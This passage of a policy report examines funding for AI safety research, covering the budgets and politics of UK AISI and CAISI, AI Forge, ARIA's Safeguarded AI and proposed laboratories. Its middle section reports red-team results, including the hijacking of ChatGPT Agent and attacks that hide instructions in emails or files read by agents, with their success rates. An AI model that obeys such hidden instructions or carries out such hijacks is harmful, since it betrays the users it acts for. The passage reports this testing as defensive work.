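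Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in such a small field. Yoshua Bengio is on the Alignment Project's expert advisory board, and LawZero, the non-profit he founded, won one of the project's grants. The board also includes a Google DeepMind scientist. UK AISI says the advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus, which is different from choosing grantees. It could reassure outsiders by publishing who stepped aside from which decisions.

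ARIA, a public body that backs the Alignment Project alongside Anthropic, has had a similar problem. Matt Clifford resigned as ARIA's chair in September 2026 over a role at Anthropic, and a parliamentary committee chair said that questions about conflicts of interest remained, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

Clear rules matter more as companies contribute more. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that, under a British plan published in October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic will together provide up to £200 million in resources for a biosecurity laboratory, about three times UK AISI's annual budget. A government could require companies to put their money into a common fund, give up any say over individual grants and accept publication of the results. It could allow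 a short delay in publication when a company needs time to fix a dangerous flaw.

### What a safety experiment costs in computing

Governments can also give researchers computing time. In January 2024, NSF launched a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which shares computers and other resources among American researchers. The first round followed a call for work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI and gave computing time to 35 projects, according to MeriTalk's *NSF, DoE Award 35 Projects First-Round Access to NAIRR Pilot*. Britain has public AI computers in Cambridge and in Bristol, where Isambard-AI has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips.

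Suppose a team wants to know whether removing certain texts from a model's training data makes it less likely to deceive people. The team trains three models on ordinary data and three on filtered data, because a difference between just two models could be due to chance. Training a model takes roughly six calculations for each of its weights for each token (a word or part of a word) it reads. For a model with 7 billion weights that reads 140 billion tokens, the total is:

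6 × 7 billion × 140 billion = 5.9 × 10²¹ calculations

A chip that performs 400 trillion calculations a second would take about 4,100 hours per model. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, one model costs about $12,000 and all six cost about $74,000. The table compares this with a smaller experiment, like those in the study by Chen and colleagues, and with a larger one. The last column assumes that the team has all of Isambard-AI to itself and uses it perfectly.

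| Experiment | Chip-hours | Cost at $3 an hour | Time on Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust a small existing model 150 times, for half an hour each | 75 | $225 | Under a minute |
| Train six models with 7 billion weights | 24,500 | $74,000 | 4.5 hours |
| Train six models with 70 billion weights | 2.45 million | $7.4 million | 19 days |

The largest models have ten times as many weights and are trained on ten times as much text, so training them costs 100 times as much. Failed attempts and testing would add to all three figures.

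Free computing time makes little difference to the first experiment, which almost any research group could afford. It helps much more with the second, although a grant might also cover the $74,000 cost, which is about an eighth of the Alignment Project's average award. The third would cost more than five times the project's usual maximum award of £1 million. A public computer could run it, but other researchers would have to wait nearly three weeks. Computing time is also of little use without people to plan the experiments and study the results. If a researcher costs $500,000 per year, as assumed earlier, that is almost seven times the cost of the chips for the second experiment.

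Cloud companies can donate computing time instead. The Alignment Project offers its grantees credits for AWS and other providers, so a team can start work without waiting for the government to build computing facilities. But credits can make a fund look larger than it is. A company that gives away computing time with a list price of £1 million may lose much less than that, especially if the chips would otherwise have been idle. Researchers also cannot use credits to pay salaries, so a fund should report cash and credits separately.

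### Access to companies' models

Researchers cannot run a model on a public computer if its developer keeps the weights secret. The Alignment Project also offers credits for companies' online services, which let researchers send questions to a model and study its answers. Researchers can look for jailbreaks this way, but most interpretability research requires access to the model's internal calculations. They also cannot use these services to compare the finished model with versions saved during training, a comparison that might show when the model began to behave deceptively.

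Researchers can do all of this with models whose developers publish the weights and the saved versions. Some of what they learn will probably apply to private models too, but they cannot assume it will. Anthropic found that a method that had worked well on small models made no clear difference to one of its commercial models.

A government could ask companies that co-fund research to provide supervised access to their models as well as money. UK AISI's staff already have priority access to leading models, so an outside researcher could design an experiment and the institute could run it without releasing the weights. The company would still have to give permission, and UK AISI would need enough staff to run other people's experiments as well as its own.

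## What do government AI safety institutes do with their budgets?

Government AI safety institutes mainly test advanced AI systems, but they also do research, help write standards and advise ministers. The British institute has about eight times the budget of the American one, CAISI. In November 2026, CAISI had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Testers at both institutes have found flaws that companies then fixed, so some of the spending has been useful, although outsiders can see only part of the work.

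### Why a government would employ its own researchers

The strongest reason is access to models before their release. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI all work with CAISI, whose scientists examine unreleased models, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* A company would take a much bigger risk if it gave the same access to dozens of university teams, since any of them might leak the model.

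Government researchers can also use classified knowledge about weapons, for example to judge whether a model's advice on making a nerve agent would work. They need secure computers and security clearances to do this.

Ministers sometimes need advice within days. If a company announced a model that can find weaknesses in the software that runs power stations, staff who had tested the company's previous model could give a minister a reasonable first opinion that week. A grant competition would take months to produce a study. In-house experts can also help a government spend its other money well, as UK AISI's researchers did when they assessed proposals for the Alignment Project.

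Independence from companies is only a limited reason to fund government AI safety institutes. Companies don't pay the institutes' researchers, but the institutes cannot require developers to give them access to models, so a team that embarrasses a developer may get less access next time. Araujo and colleagues note that the institutes' close relations with industry have been productive but could affect their impartiality. For car safety in the United States, by contrast, a federal agency crash-tests vehicles, publishes the data and sets national standards.

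### Low pay and changing orders

Governments pay far less than AI companies. In 2025, UK AISI advertised technical jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000, and the ordinary US civil-service scale stopped at $195,200. Some researchers accept lower pay because the work gives them influence and early access to models. Araujo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that UK AISI had attracted some of the world's best AI safety experts. But people who join for the work may leave when someone else offers similar work and better pay, as several of UK AISI's alignment researchers did when they went to Resolution.

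In-house research is not cheap, even though salaries are low. The President's 2027 budget proposes about $16 million more for CAISI, which would also support 34 new posts. The increase comes to about $472,000 per post, close to the $500,000 per researcher assumed earlier. Computing and other costs presumably take up much of the money. Filling the posts would take time, especially where applicants need security clearance.

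Politicians can change an institute's purpose without changing its budget. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI and told it to compare American AI systems with those of adversaries. Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* cites an earlier Wired report that staff had been told to make reducing "ideological bias" in AI systems a priority. The institute had $10 million for 2024/2025, and CAISI had up to $10 million for 2026.

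Britain also renamed its institute in February 2025 and put more emphasis on crime and national security, but the institute's funding grew. University research is somewhat better protected from this kind of redirection, because a researcher with a grant follows an agreed proposal. American agencies still cancelled many university grants in 2025.

### The British and American institutes compared

| | UK AISI | CAISI |
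|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About £66M ($89M) | $10M to $11M |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, by its own count | About a dozen in October 2024 |
| Main work | Testing, research on safeguards and alignment, outside grants | Testing, measurement and standards |
| Legal basis | Part of a ministry, with no law of its own | Part of NIST, with no law of its own |
| Power to inspect models | None without the company's consent | None without the company's consent |

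The British government first committed money in April 2023, when it gave £100 million to a taskforce that became the institute later that year. The institute reportedly received £240 million in 2025. This was probably a multi-year settlement, because it would last about three and a half years at £66 million a year.

Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of UK AISI's, which roughly matches the table's figures of between an eighth and a ninth. The comparison overstates the difference in spending on testing, because UK AISI also pays for outside research and CAISI does not.

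Neither institute has a secure legal position. A British minister could close or merge UK AISI without asking Parliament to repeal a law, and the Commerce Secretary reorganised CAISI in much the same way. Establishing the institutes in law would make such changes harder, but it would not guarantee funding.

Official figures for other countries are harder to compare. When Canada's government announced the launch of its institute in November 2024, it gave an initial budget of C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year. Singapore gave its Digital Trust Centre about $37 million in 2022, but the centre only became the country's AI safety institute in 2024, so much of that money may have paid for other work. Araujo and colleagues could not find a clear budget for Japan's institute.

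### CAISI's budget in Congress

Congress gave its fiscal 2026 instructions on the $55 million for NIST's AI work, including up to $10 million for CAISI, in a statement accompanying the law. Agencies can sometimes treat such statements as advice, but Congress directed them to follow this one, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*.

The President's request for fiscal 2027 would more than double CAISI's budget, from $11 million to $28 million according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) gives the new total as $27 million because it leaves about $0.9 million of general adjustments to NIST's AI budget out of CAISI's share.

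About $11 million of the increase would pay for evaluating American and foreign AI systems, including their weaknesses and any threats to national security. Another $5 million would go to researching and publishing evaluations of leading models, and to promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". Only some of that $5 million would count as safety research.

The rest of NIST would shrink. Funding for its laboratory programmes would fall from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, including cuts of $28 million to quantum research and $19 million to biotechnology. The biotechnology cut could indirectly hurt AI safety if CAISI's testers rely on NIST's biologists for help studying biological threats.

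Neither chamber had passed a final budget for NIST by early December 2026. The House committee's bill provides $725 million for NIST's research, $119 million less than in 2026 and $4 million less than the President requested, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The bill could still cover the request for CAISI, which is under 4 per cent of the $725 million.

The Senate's draft would give NIST as a whole $1.1 billion, compared with $854 million in the President's request (Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*). The House total is about $1.3 billion, or $1.03 billion without the outside projects that members of Congress chose. These totals don't specify CAISI's share, which will probably depend on instructions like those for 2026.

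A stopgap law keeps agencies at roughly their 2026 funding until 11 December. By late November, the House had passed only three of the 12 annual spending bills and the Senate none (Akin, *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame*, 2026). Another stopgap is the most likely outcome. The White House has reportedly suggested one lasting until 31 March, while some Democrats prefer February (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026).

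Stopgap funding until 31 March would delay CAISI's growth by half a year. At $11 million a year, CAISI would have spent about $5.5 million by then. If Congress then gave it $28 million for the full year, it would have $22.5 million left for six months, about four times its previous rate of spending. CAISI could hardly hire and train 34 people fast enough to spend that money well, so it would need permission to carry some of it into the next year.

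The elections on 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers from 3 January. Senator Patty Murray, who is set to lead the Senate Appropriations Committee, wants a short stopgap funding bill so that the new majority can shape the final bills. Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate and the President's signature. A larger CAISI budget has a fair chance because the President asked for it and leading members of both parties have backed the centre. Democrats might also make the money conditional on CAISI publishing its results again, though none of the party's spending leaders has announced this.

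The President might still block money that Congress has appropriated. In a "pocket rescission", the President asks Congress to cancel money so late in the fiscal year that it expires before Congress can decide. Akin expects Murray and her House counterpart, Rosa DeLauro, to demand limits on the practice. Without such limits, an agency that had planned to hire with its new budget could lose the money in September.

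### What happened to the $100 million a year

The largest sum proposed for CAISI was in the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026. According to FedScoop, it would have authorised $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that its drafters split the proposal into 11 bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees.

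In June, the House Science Committee approved a bill on CAISI that authorises only $20 million a year. Committee chairman Brian Babin said he supported a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill, Roll Call reported. The vote was unanimous, which suggests that members disagreed more about the amount than about whether CAISI should exist.

The President has asked for $28 million for CAISI for 2027, but the bill would set a limit of $20 million. If it became law unchanged, a member of the House could object to the extra $8 million as unauthorised, so a bill meant to strengthen CAISI could make it harder to fund. Congress could avoid this by raising the limit or waiving the rule that allows such objections.

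The table shows where each sum stood in early December.

| Sum for CAISI | Fiscal years | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10M | 2026 | Enacted; stopgap continues roughly this level until 11 December |
| $27M or $28M | 2027 | Requested by the President; no final appropriation |
| $20M a year | 2027–2032 | Approved in committee; no House vote by mid-September |
| $100M a year | 2027–2029 | Clause in a draft that its authors split up |

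In September, Obernolte hoped to recombine the bills for a House vote in December. That now looks unlikely, because the Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026) does not list the AI package among the Republicans' last priorities. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January lapses, and its supporters must reintroduce it.

The partnership behind the draft is also weakening. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, the part of the draft that sets safety rules for the most advanced systems, and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to Politico reporting cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). However, more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which could provide sponsors for a new CAISI bill. They would presumably have to decide the funding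 amount from scratch.

Many outside organisations want CAISI to have a larger budget. In April, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations, including universities, advocacy groups and technology companies, asked the House to increase funding for NIST and CAISI, without naming a sum. OpenAI also asked for more money and support for the centre. Companies may value expert testing, but they may also prefer a voluntary tester to a regulator with power over them, so their support does not prove that the money would make AI safer.

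### Closer to the White House

CAISI had three leaders in 2026. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has been acting director since. In the autumn the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The committee's bill would rename it again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

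By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed. In October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official said the move was necessary because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

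The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two anonymous former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions. The October report also relied on unnamed officials, some of whom still worked for the administration. The two reports broadly support each other, but neither shows that anyone has changed a test result.

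Critics worry that the White House could alter or play down findings that would upset technology companies. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, also argues that treating safety as a national security issue makes it easier to keep decisions secret. It is reasonable for CAISI to withhold instructions for jailbreaking a model, because they can help attackers. But that does not explain why all its reports stopped, since it could still publish the model's overall results.

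Political control could also cause CAISI to lose the cooperation it depends on. In June the Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of, temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic, after a dispute involving the company's models and the Pentagon. A company in a similar dispute might reasonably hesitate to show an unreleased model to officials who report to the White House.

Supporters of the change plausibly argue that an office close to the President gets more attention and perhaps more money. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force reports directly to the President and his chief of staff, according to the Hindustan Times. A finding that reaches them could delay a dangerous release more quickly than a paper on NIST's website.

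The President's request for $28 million is only weak evidence that closeness increases funding. The administration published it in April, the same month that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI, and officials must have prepared it earlier. Supporters will have a stronger case if the administration requests much more than $28 million for 2028 and Congress agrees.

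### What the institutes' research has added

The clearest benefit has been finding flaws in products that companies had already checked. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI reports that CAISI found two new weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's team combined ordinary software flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The combined attack could have let an attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on other websites. It worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

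UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and reported more than a dozen weaknesses. OpenAI gave the institute's researchers unreleased versions of the safeguards and let them read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, access that few university teams could have got. This account comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in showing that the partnership worked, but it is fairly credible because OpenAI was also admitting that outsiders had found weaknesses in its safeguards.

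The institutes have also improved the tests. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the US institute studied attacks in which someone hides instructions in an email or file that an AI agent will read. The strongest attack in an existing public test succeeded 11 per cent of the time against an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institute then worked with UK AISI to develop new attacks on some of the test's tasks, and tried them on tasks it had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time, so anyone relying on the original test would have badly underestimated the danger.

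They also repeated each attack 25 times, because real attackers can keep trying. The average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. If every attempt on every task had an independent 57 per cent chance of working, at least one of the 25 would almost always succeed. The smaller rise implies that the attack failed nearly every time on some tasks, which is useful to a developer trying to work out what protects those tasks.

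Other published work depended less on being inside government. In September 2025, CAISI reported that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents using leading American models to follow malicious instructions. With a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. These findings are useful, but a university could have run the same tests because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights. The result also suited an administration that wanted to promote American AI.

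UK AISI's Inspect, a free set of software tools for building and running evaluations, may prove as valuable as any single test. Research groups that use it save the time they would have spent writing their own tools. The institute gets nothing back from most users, so Inspect is a good example of work that companies have little reason to fund.

CAISI's cost is small relative to these benefits. If a statistical life is valued at $14.2 million, preventing one expected death a year would justify its annual budget. Nobody can measure whether it does this, and because CAISI has stopped publishing, it is hard to tell even whether its testing is as good as it was. Unpublished tests can still lead a company to fix a flaw, but they do not help other researchers or show Congress what it is paying for.

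The work is also getting harder. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist joining the University of California, Berkeley, says there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents act. A test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight would miss a serious mistake made along the way, so evaluators have to examine every step. At $472,000 per post, CAISI's current $11 million would pay for about 23 people to do this and everything else Congress expects of it.

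## Can mission-led programmes or a dedicated laboratory do better than grants?

Mission-led programmes probably do better than ordinary grants when a funder can set a clear technical goal and tell within a year or so which teams are getting closer to it. American energy start-ups backed by such a programme patented more than similar firms, but did no better as businesses. The two main examples in AI safety have few results so far. AI Forge in the United States had announced no projects by late October 2026, and Britain's Safeguarded AI changed its aim partway through. Permanent laboratories suit work that needs many years or a large staff, but they usually cost more and take longer to start.

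### How a mission-led programme works

The model for mission-led programmes comes from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), founded in 1958. DARPA hires programme managers, usually for three to five years. Each manager chooses a technical goal that looks barely achievable, picks several teams with different approaches and agrees milestones with them. The manager can move funding from teams that miss their milestones to teams that are doing well. With a peer-reviewed grant, researchers choose the project and the funder rarely intervenes before it ends.

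*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) identifies two key elements of the model, which are flexible administrative rules and managers with real authority to design programmes, select projects and direct them. IFP's *Fund Organizations Not Projects* (2022) similarly argues that research works better when the people who design it also control the money. It adds that federal funders tend to avoid risk even when their job is to fund innovative research.

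The power to stop projects is useful only if the manager can tell which ones are failing. Suppose a funder has $40 million, and each idea has a 10 per cent chance of success if it receives $10 million. The funder could back four ideas fully, or give 12 ideas $2 million each and then another $8 million to each of the best two.

| How the funder spends $40 million | Chance of at least one success |
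|---|---|
| Four ideas, fully funded from the start | 34% |
| Twelve ideas, then the best two, if milestones show which ideas work | 72% |
| Twelve ideas, then two of them, if milestones show nothing | 19% |

The mission-led approach is twice as likely to succeed as funding four projects and leaving them alone if its milestones are good, but only about half as likely if they are useless, because the manager then spends $20 million on ideas that are dropped at random. A jailbreak detector has good milestones, since a team of attackers can test it every few months. Work on a theory of how deception arises during training might produce nothing measurable for years, so an ordinary grant suits it better.

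### Which problems suit the model?

Azoulay and colleagues think the model works best for research with a practical mission, on early-stage technologies, in fields where researchers struggle to get good ideas funded. New technologies often improve slowly at first, then quickly, and then level off. A manager can make the most difference near the beginning, when a modest sum may show that an approach works at all.

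Much of AI safety fits this description. Interpretability is a young field, and companies have weak reasons to fund some of the other research. But the mission is harder to define. A manager can't measure progress towards a goal as broad as "make AI safe". Finding hidden instructions in a model nine times out of ten is a testable goal, but it covers only a small part of the problem. A manager who chooses a goal because it is easy to measure could end up solving only a minor problem.

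### What happened in energy research

The best evidence comes from ARPA-E, an agency that the US Department of Energy modelled on DARPA. A 2017 study, cited in ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2018), found that ARPA-E projects were about five times as likely as the department's other research projects to produce both a patent and a scientific publication. Part of this difference is probably because the department's Office of Science funds basic research, which rarely leads directly to patents, while ARPA-E looks for projects that combine discovery and invention.

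*Patenting and Business Outcomes for Cleantech Startups* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) compared the outcomes of 25 start-ups from ARPA-E's first group of 60 award winners with those of 1,262 other clean-energy start-ups of the same age, according to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone*. UMass Amherst reports that the ARPA-E start-ups patented at twice the rate of similar firms, and that start-ups with money from other government programmes had no such advantage.

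The business results were less impressive. Goldstein and colleagues measured venture capital, survival, acquisitions and stock-market listings. The start-ups ARPA-E funded did better than the applicants it rejected, but not significantly better than other clean-energy start-ups. The agency helped firms invent but did not get them past the "valley of death", the period when a new technology works but has too few customers.

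This is weaker evidence than Howell's comparison of firms that narrowly won or missed small energy grants. ARPA-E's managers chose the firms they thought best, so its winners might have patented more anyway. With only 25 start-ups, a few unusual firms could also change the averages a lot.

A safety programme could meet its own valley of death if, for example, it developed a good way to detect deception that developers never used because it slowed their models down. A programme manager can reduce this risk by involving developers early, but cannot make them adopt the method. According to the University of Cambridge, Goldstein has also warned that ARPA agencies are "not a one-size-fits-all solution" and that there is no evidence the model would work well for general science.

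### AI Forge

In June 2026, DARPA, NSF and CAISI set out AI Forge, a programme to fund university research on AI for national security. DARPA's *AI Forge* argues that military and intelligence agencies need AI systems that work when lives are at stake, act faster than people can supervise and meet strict certification standards. Companies invest little in these problems because they offer no immediate commercial payoff.

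The programme covers interpretability, adversarial robustness and AI control. DARPA uses "control" broadly, to mean making AI systems reliably do what people intend, so the term includes much of what other researchers call alignment. Eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies helped choose the research problems at a workshop in January 2026. DARPA plans to update the list of problems every six months.

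According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, each university may submit one five-page proposal per round to Riverside Research, the non-profit that runs the competition. A governing council chooses teams to present their ideas at a Pitch Day and then selects the winners. The winners have 12 months to do the work and demonstrate the results to the council. New rounds should open about every six months.

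This differs from the usual DARPA model, in which one manager makes the main decisions. A council can draw on more expertise, but it may prefer projects that nobody objects to. AI Forge has more than ten government sponsors, including the Army, the Navy and US Cyber Command, and they may want quite different things.

DARPA and NSF have not announced a total budget. The DARPA manager in charge, Matthew Marge, told universities to expect projects worth $750,000 to $3 million or more, in *Launching University RFI and Critical AI Challenges Report* (2026). The first round apparently capped each project at $1.5 million, excluding cloud computing, and DARPA expects to make "several" awards a year. Eight awards a year would cost $12 million at the first round's cap or $24 million at $3 million each. The lower figure is slightly more than CAISI's whole budget.

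The research does not seem to have begun. In late August 2026, GovSignals, which operates the programme's website, listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects. By late October, DARPA had reported no awards on its programme page, although it may have been negotiating some. If all 129 institutions compete for eight awards, about 6 per cent will succeed, a slightly lower rate than in the Alignment Project.

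One year is very short for a university project. If it takes three months to recruit a researcher, that person has nine months left to do the work. Lead researchers need to spend only 20 per cent of their time on the project, so AI Forge will probably suit professors who already have a team. A successful team could apply again, but it would have to compete with other applicants and propose work that fits the latest list of problems.

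The programme's greatest attraction is that DARPA promises university researchers computing power and models on the scale that leading companies use, which ordinary grants rarely provide. DARPA tells companies that in return they will gain credibility with national-security customers and help from talented academics. This could partly solve the access problem, though companies may be less eager to support research that could embarrass them.

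Winners should release their work under a permissive open-source licence, which lets anyone use and change it for free. A method for monitoring a military AI agent could therefore also help a hospital or a bank. But lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents, and foreign researchers in other roles need approval. National laboratories cannot take part, which excludes some of the government's weapons experts.

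AI Forge could also speed up the use of AI by the armed forces. According to NSF, the programme's hypothesis is that early-stage research will help industry and federal agencies adopt AI faster. Better safeguards are welcome if agencies will deploy these systems anyway, but the programme is more worrying if poor reliability is the main obstacle to military AI, because removing that obstacle could lead to wider use.

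### Safeguarded AI and mathematical guarantees

Britain's ARIA has a larger programme, Safeguarded AI, with £59 million (about £17 million a year) for work that began in mid-2024 and should end in late 2027. The original goal was to build a "gatekeeper", which ARIA described as an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks from other AI agents. It was meant to provide numerical safety guarantees like those people expect for nuclear power and passenger aircraft.

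Such a guarantee needs a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a proof that the system stays within those limits. Suppose an AI system controls a water tank 6 metres high. Every hour it drains a fifth of the water, and then at most 1 metre flows in. If the level is 5 metres or lower now, the highest it can be in an hour is:

0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5 metres

The same is true every hour after that, so the tank never overflows. Even if an AI system took a long time to find this proof, checking it takes one line of arithmetic, so people do not have to trust the system that found it.

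They do have to trust the model of the world. If a storm adds 3 metres in an hour, the level could reach 0.8 × 5 + 3 = 7 metres, and the tank would overflow even though the proof contains no mistake. Engineers can usually put reasonable limits on rainfall, but nobody knows how to write an equally good model of everything a general-purpose chatbot might cause people to do. This helps explain why experts disagree so much about this approach.

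ARIA has since changed all three parts of the programme.

| Part | Original plan | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Languages and software for writing models and checking proofs | Expanded and fully funded |
| Machine learning | One £18 million grant to a non-profit | Cancelled, with the money moved to tools |
| Applications | Uses such as energy networks and clinical trials | Mainly cybersecurity |

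The £18 million was almost a third of the budget. ARIA had funded up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals, then stopped the competition shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, the programme director at the time, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models were improving faster than he had expected, which meant that many of the abilities ARIA wanted to pay for would soon exist anyway. He already thought it more likely than not that no team would win. A colleague suggested stopping at once, and ARIA's chief executive agreed during a call.

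This shows what a mission-led programme can do that a normal grant competition cannot. ARIA avoided spending £18 million on work that companies were likely to do anyway. But the original forecast was wrong, and the teams had already spent months on their proposals. The people who designed the programme also decided how to change it, so outsiders have to trust their judgement on both decisions.

In *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, gives a second reason for the change. She writes that countries are now less likely to agree in time on using gatekeepers for powerful AI. The programme instead aims to make society more resilient, starting with software that is hard to break into.

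That is a useful goal, but it is quite different from the original one. Secure software would limit the damage a hostile AI agent could do without making the agent safer. Delaney and colleagues' definition of technical AI safety research excludes cyber defence, so much of the new applications work would not count under it.

An earlier DARPA programme gives good reason to think verified software can work. Researchers used mathematical proofs to secure critical software, including part of the system on a helicopter that could carry a crew, and the software withstood attacks by experts. But the amount of work required grew quickly with the size of the software. ARIA is betting that AI agents can now write most of the proofs.

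The programme's results so far are modest. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Some of the theory projects have closed, while others, including those at Oxford and York, are still running. ARIA has not yet announced a verified system in everyday use.

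The next stage should be easier to judge. ARIA says teams will build security software in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will attack each system. Milestones like these make a mission-led programme worthwhile. ARIA may make no awards in a quarter if the proposals are not good enough.

The tools could also make AI more capable. Dalrymple expects leading companies to use them to train models in formal reasoning, and calls this a "win-win" because better models will then use the tools more effectively. Skill at writing proofs is probably less dangerous than many other abilities, but a safety funder should still count the added capability as a possible downside.

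### Focused research organisations and X-Labs

Some research needs a stable team for longer than a project lasts. A focused research organisation (FRO) is a non-profit set up to build one tool or dataset, typically over about five years with a budget of tens of millions of dollars. It hires engineers and managers as a start-up would, but gives the result away. The Lean FRO, for example, launched in 2023 to improve Lean, a programming language that lets computers check mathematical proofs. Universities rarely do such work because maintaining software produces few papers, and companies cannot easily sell something that everyone can copy.

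In AI safety, an organisation like this could train a family of open models and save hundreds of versions of each, so that researchers could see when deceptive behaviour first appears. Thirty staff for five years would cost $75 million at $500,000 a year each. Training six models with 70 billion weights each would add roughly $7.4 million at the chip prices assumed earlier. AI Forge could fund about 55 projects with the same money, but 55 separate teams working for a year each would be unlikely to produce a consistent set of models.

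AI changes quickly, so the tool could become obsolete within five years, and an organisation created for one purpose has little reason to admit that nobody needs its product any more. A funder could release the money in stages, as Coefficient Giving did with its grant to Resolution, and require an outside review after two years.

NSF's X-Labs initiative also funds organisations rather than individual projects. An early version, which NSF announced in December 2025 as Tech Labs, proposed about $10 million to $50 million a year for each team. Even $10 million a year is almost as much as NSF gave in total to all 11 of its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems projects. NSF could afford a few such laboratories, since it invests over $700 million a year in AI, according to its *Super Intelligence*. But X-Labs is not reserved for safety, so a safety team would have to compete with teams in other fields.

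An X-Lab could change direction more easily than a focused research organisation, because its funding would not depend on finishing one product. It would also be harder to judge whether the money was well spent. IFP's case for independent organisations rests largely on privately managed research being efficient, but a private laboratory with secure public funding may lose some of the pressure that makes it efficient.

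### National laboratories

National laboratories already have secure buildings, powerful computers and staff with security clearances, all of which are expensive and slow for a new organisation to acquire. The US Department of Energy's laboratories also employ people who understand nuclear weapons, so they can study dangers that a university could not safely investigate. In 2025, for example, Anthropic announced that it had worked with the department's nuclear security agency and laboratories on a system for spotting dangerous conversations about nuclear technology.

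A new safety group of 50 people would cost about $25 million a year at the rate used above, and less if it could use existing computers. It could start sooner than a new institution, though new staff might still wait months for clearance. Secrecy is a bigger problem, because if a group studying nuclear risks finds a general weakness in AI models, its managers may classify the whole result, including the parts that would help other safety researchers. A government could reduce this problem by splitting the work between a classified team and one that normally publishes.

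National laboratories also have other priorities. The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up science, made 278 awards in its first phase, including 87 to national laboratories, according to UW–Madison (2026). The university's five awards were worth $500,000 to $750,000 each. If the others were similar, the first phase cost between $139 million and $209 million, more than ten times CAISI's annual budget. Laboratories that want to grow have a good financial reason to focus on using AI rather than making it safer.

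### A CERN for AI safety

Some researchers and politicians want several countries to create a joint AI laboratory like CERN, the European particle physics centre near Geneva. CERN exists because no European country wanted to pay for the largest particle accelerators alone. The same reasoning applies to safety research, since each country can use methods that another has paid for. Countries would share the cost of a joint laboratory, which could give scientists from smaller countries computing power they would not get at home.

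A laboratory's cost depends mainly on whether it trains its own leading models. Without large training runs, a laboratory with 200 researchers at $500,000 each would cost about $100 million a year, roughly the combined budget of the British and American AI safety institutes. Training one model a year at $388 million would raise the total to almost $500 million, before counting failed experiments. Governments have supported scientific projects on this scale, such as CERN, which costs over 1 billion Swiss francs a year.

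A laboratory that trained its own models would not need to ask companies for access. It would also be another developer of powerful AI, which might speed up the race it was meant to make safer. If its models fell behind commercial ones, its research would become less relevant. A laboratory that worked on open models, or on company models under agreed conditions, would be cheaper and less risky but would still depend on developers.

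CERN is a poor model for a laboratory that has to keep secrets. Its founding agreement rules out military work and requires it to make its results public. It can do this because discoveries about particles have little immediate military or commercial value. An AI laboratory would have to protect its model weights and any instructions for building weapons, and each additional member country would make a leak more likely. Restricting membership to close allies would reduce that risk but exclude China, whose developers also need safety methods.

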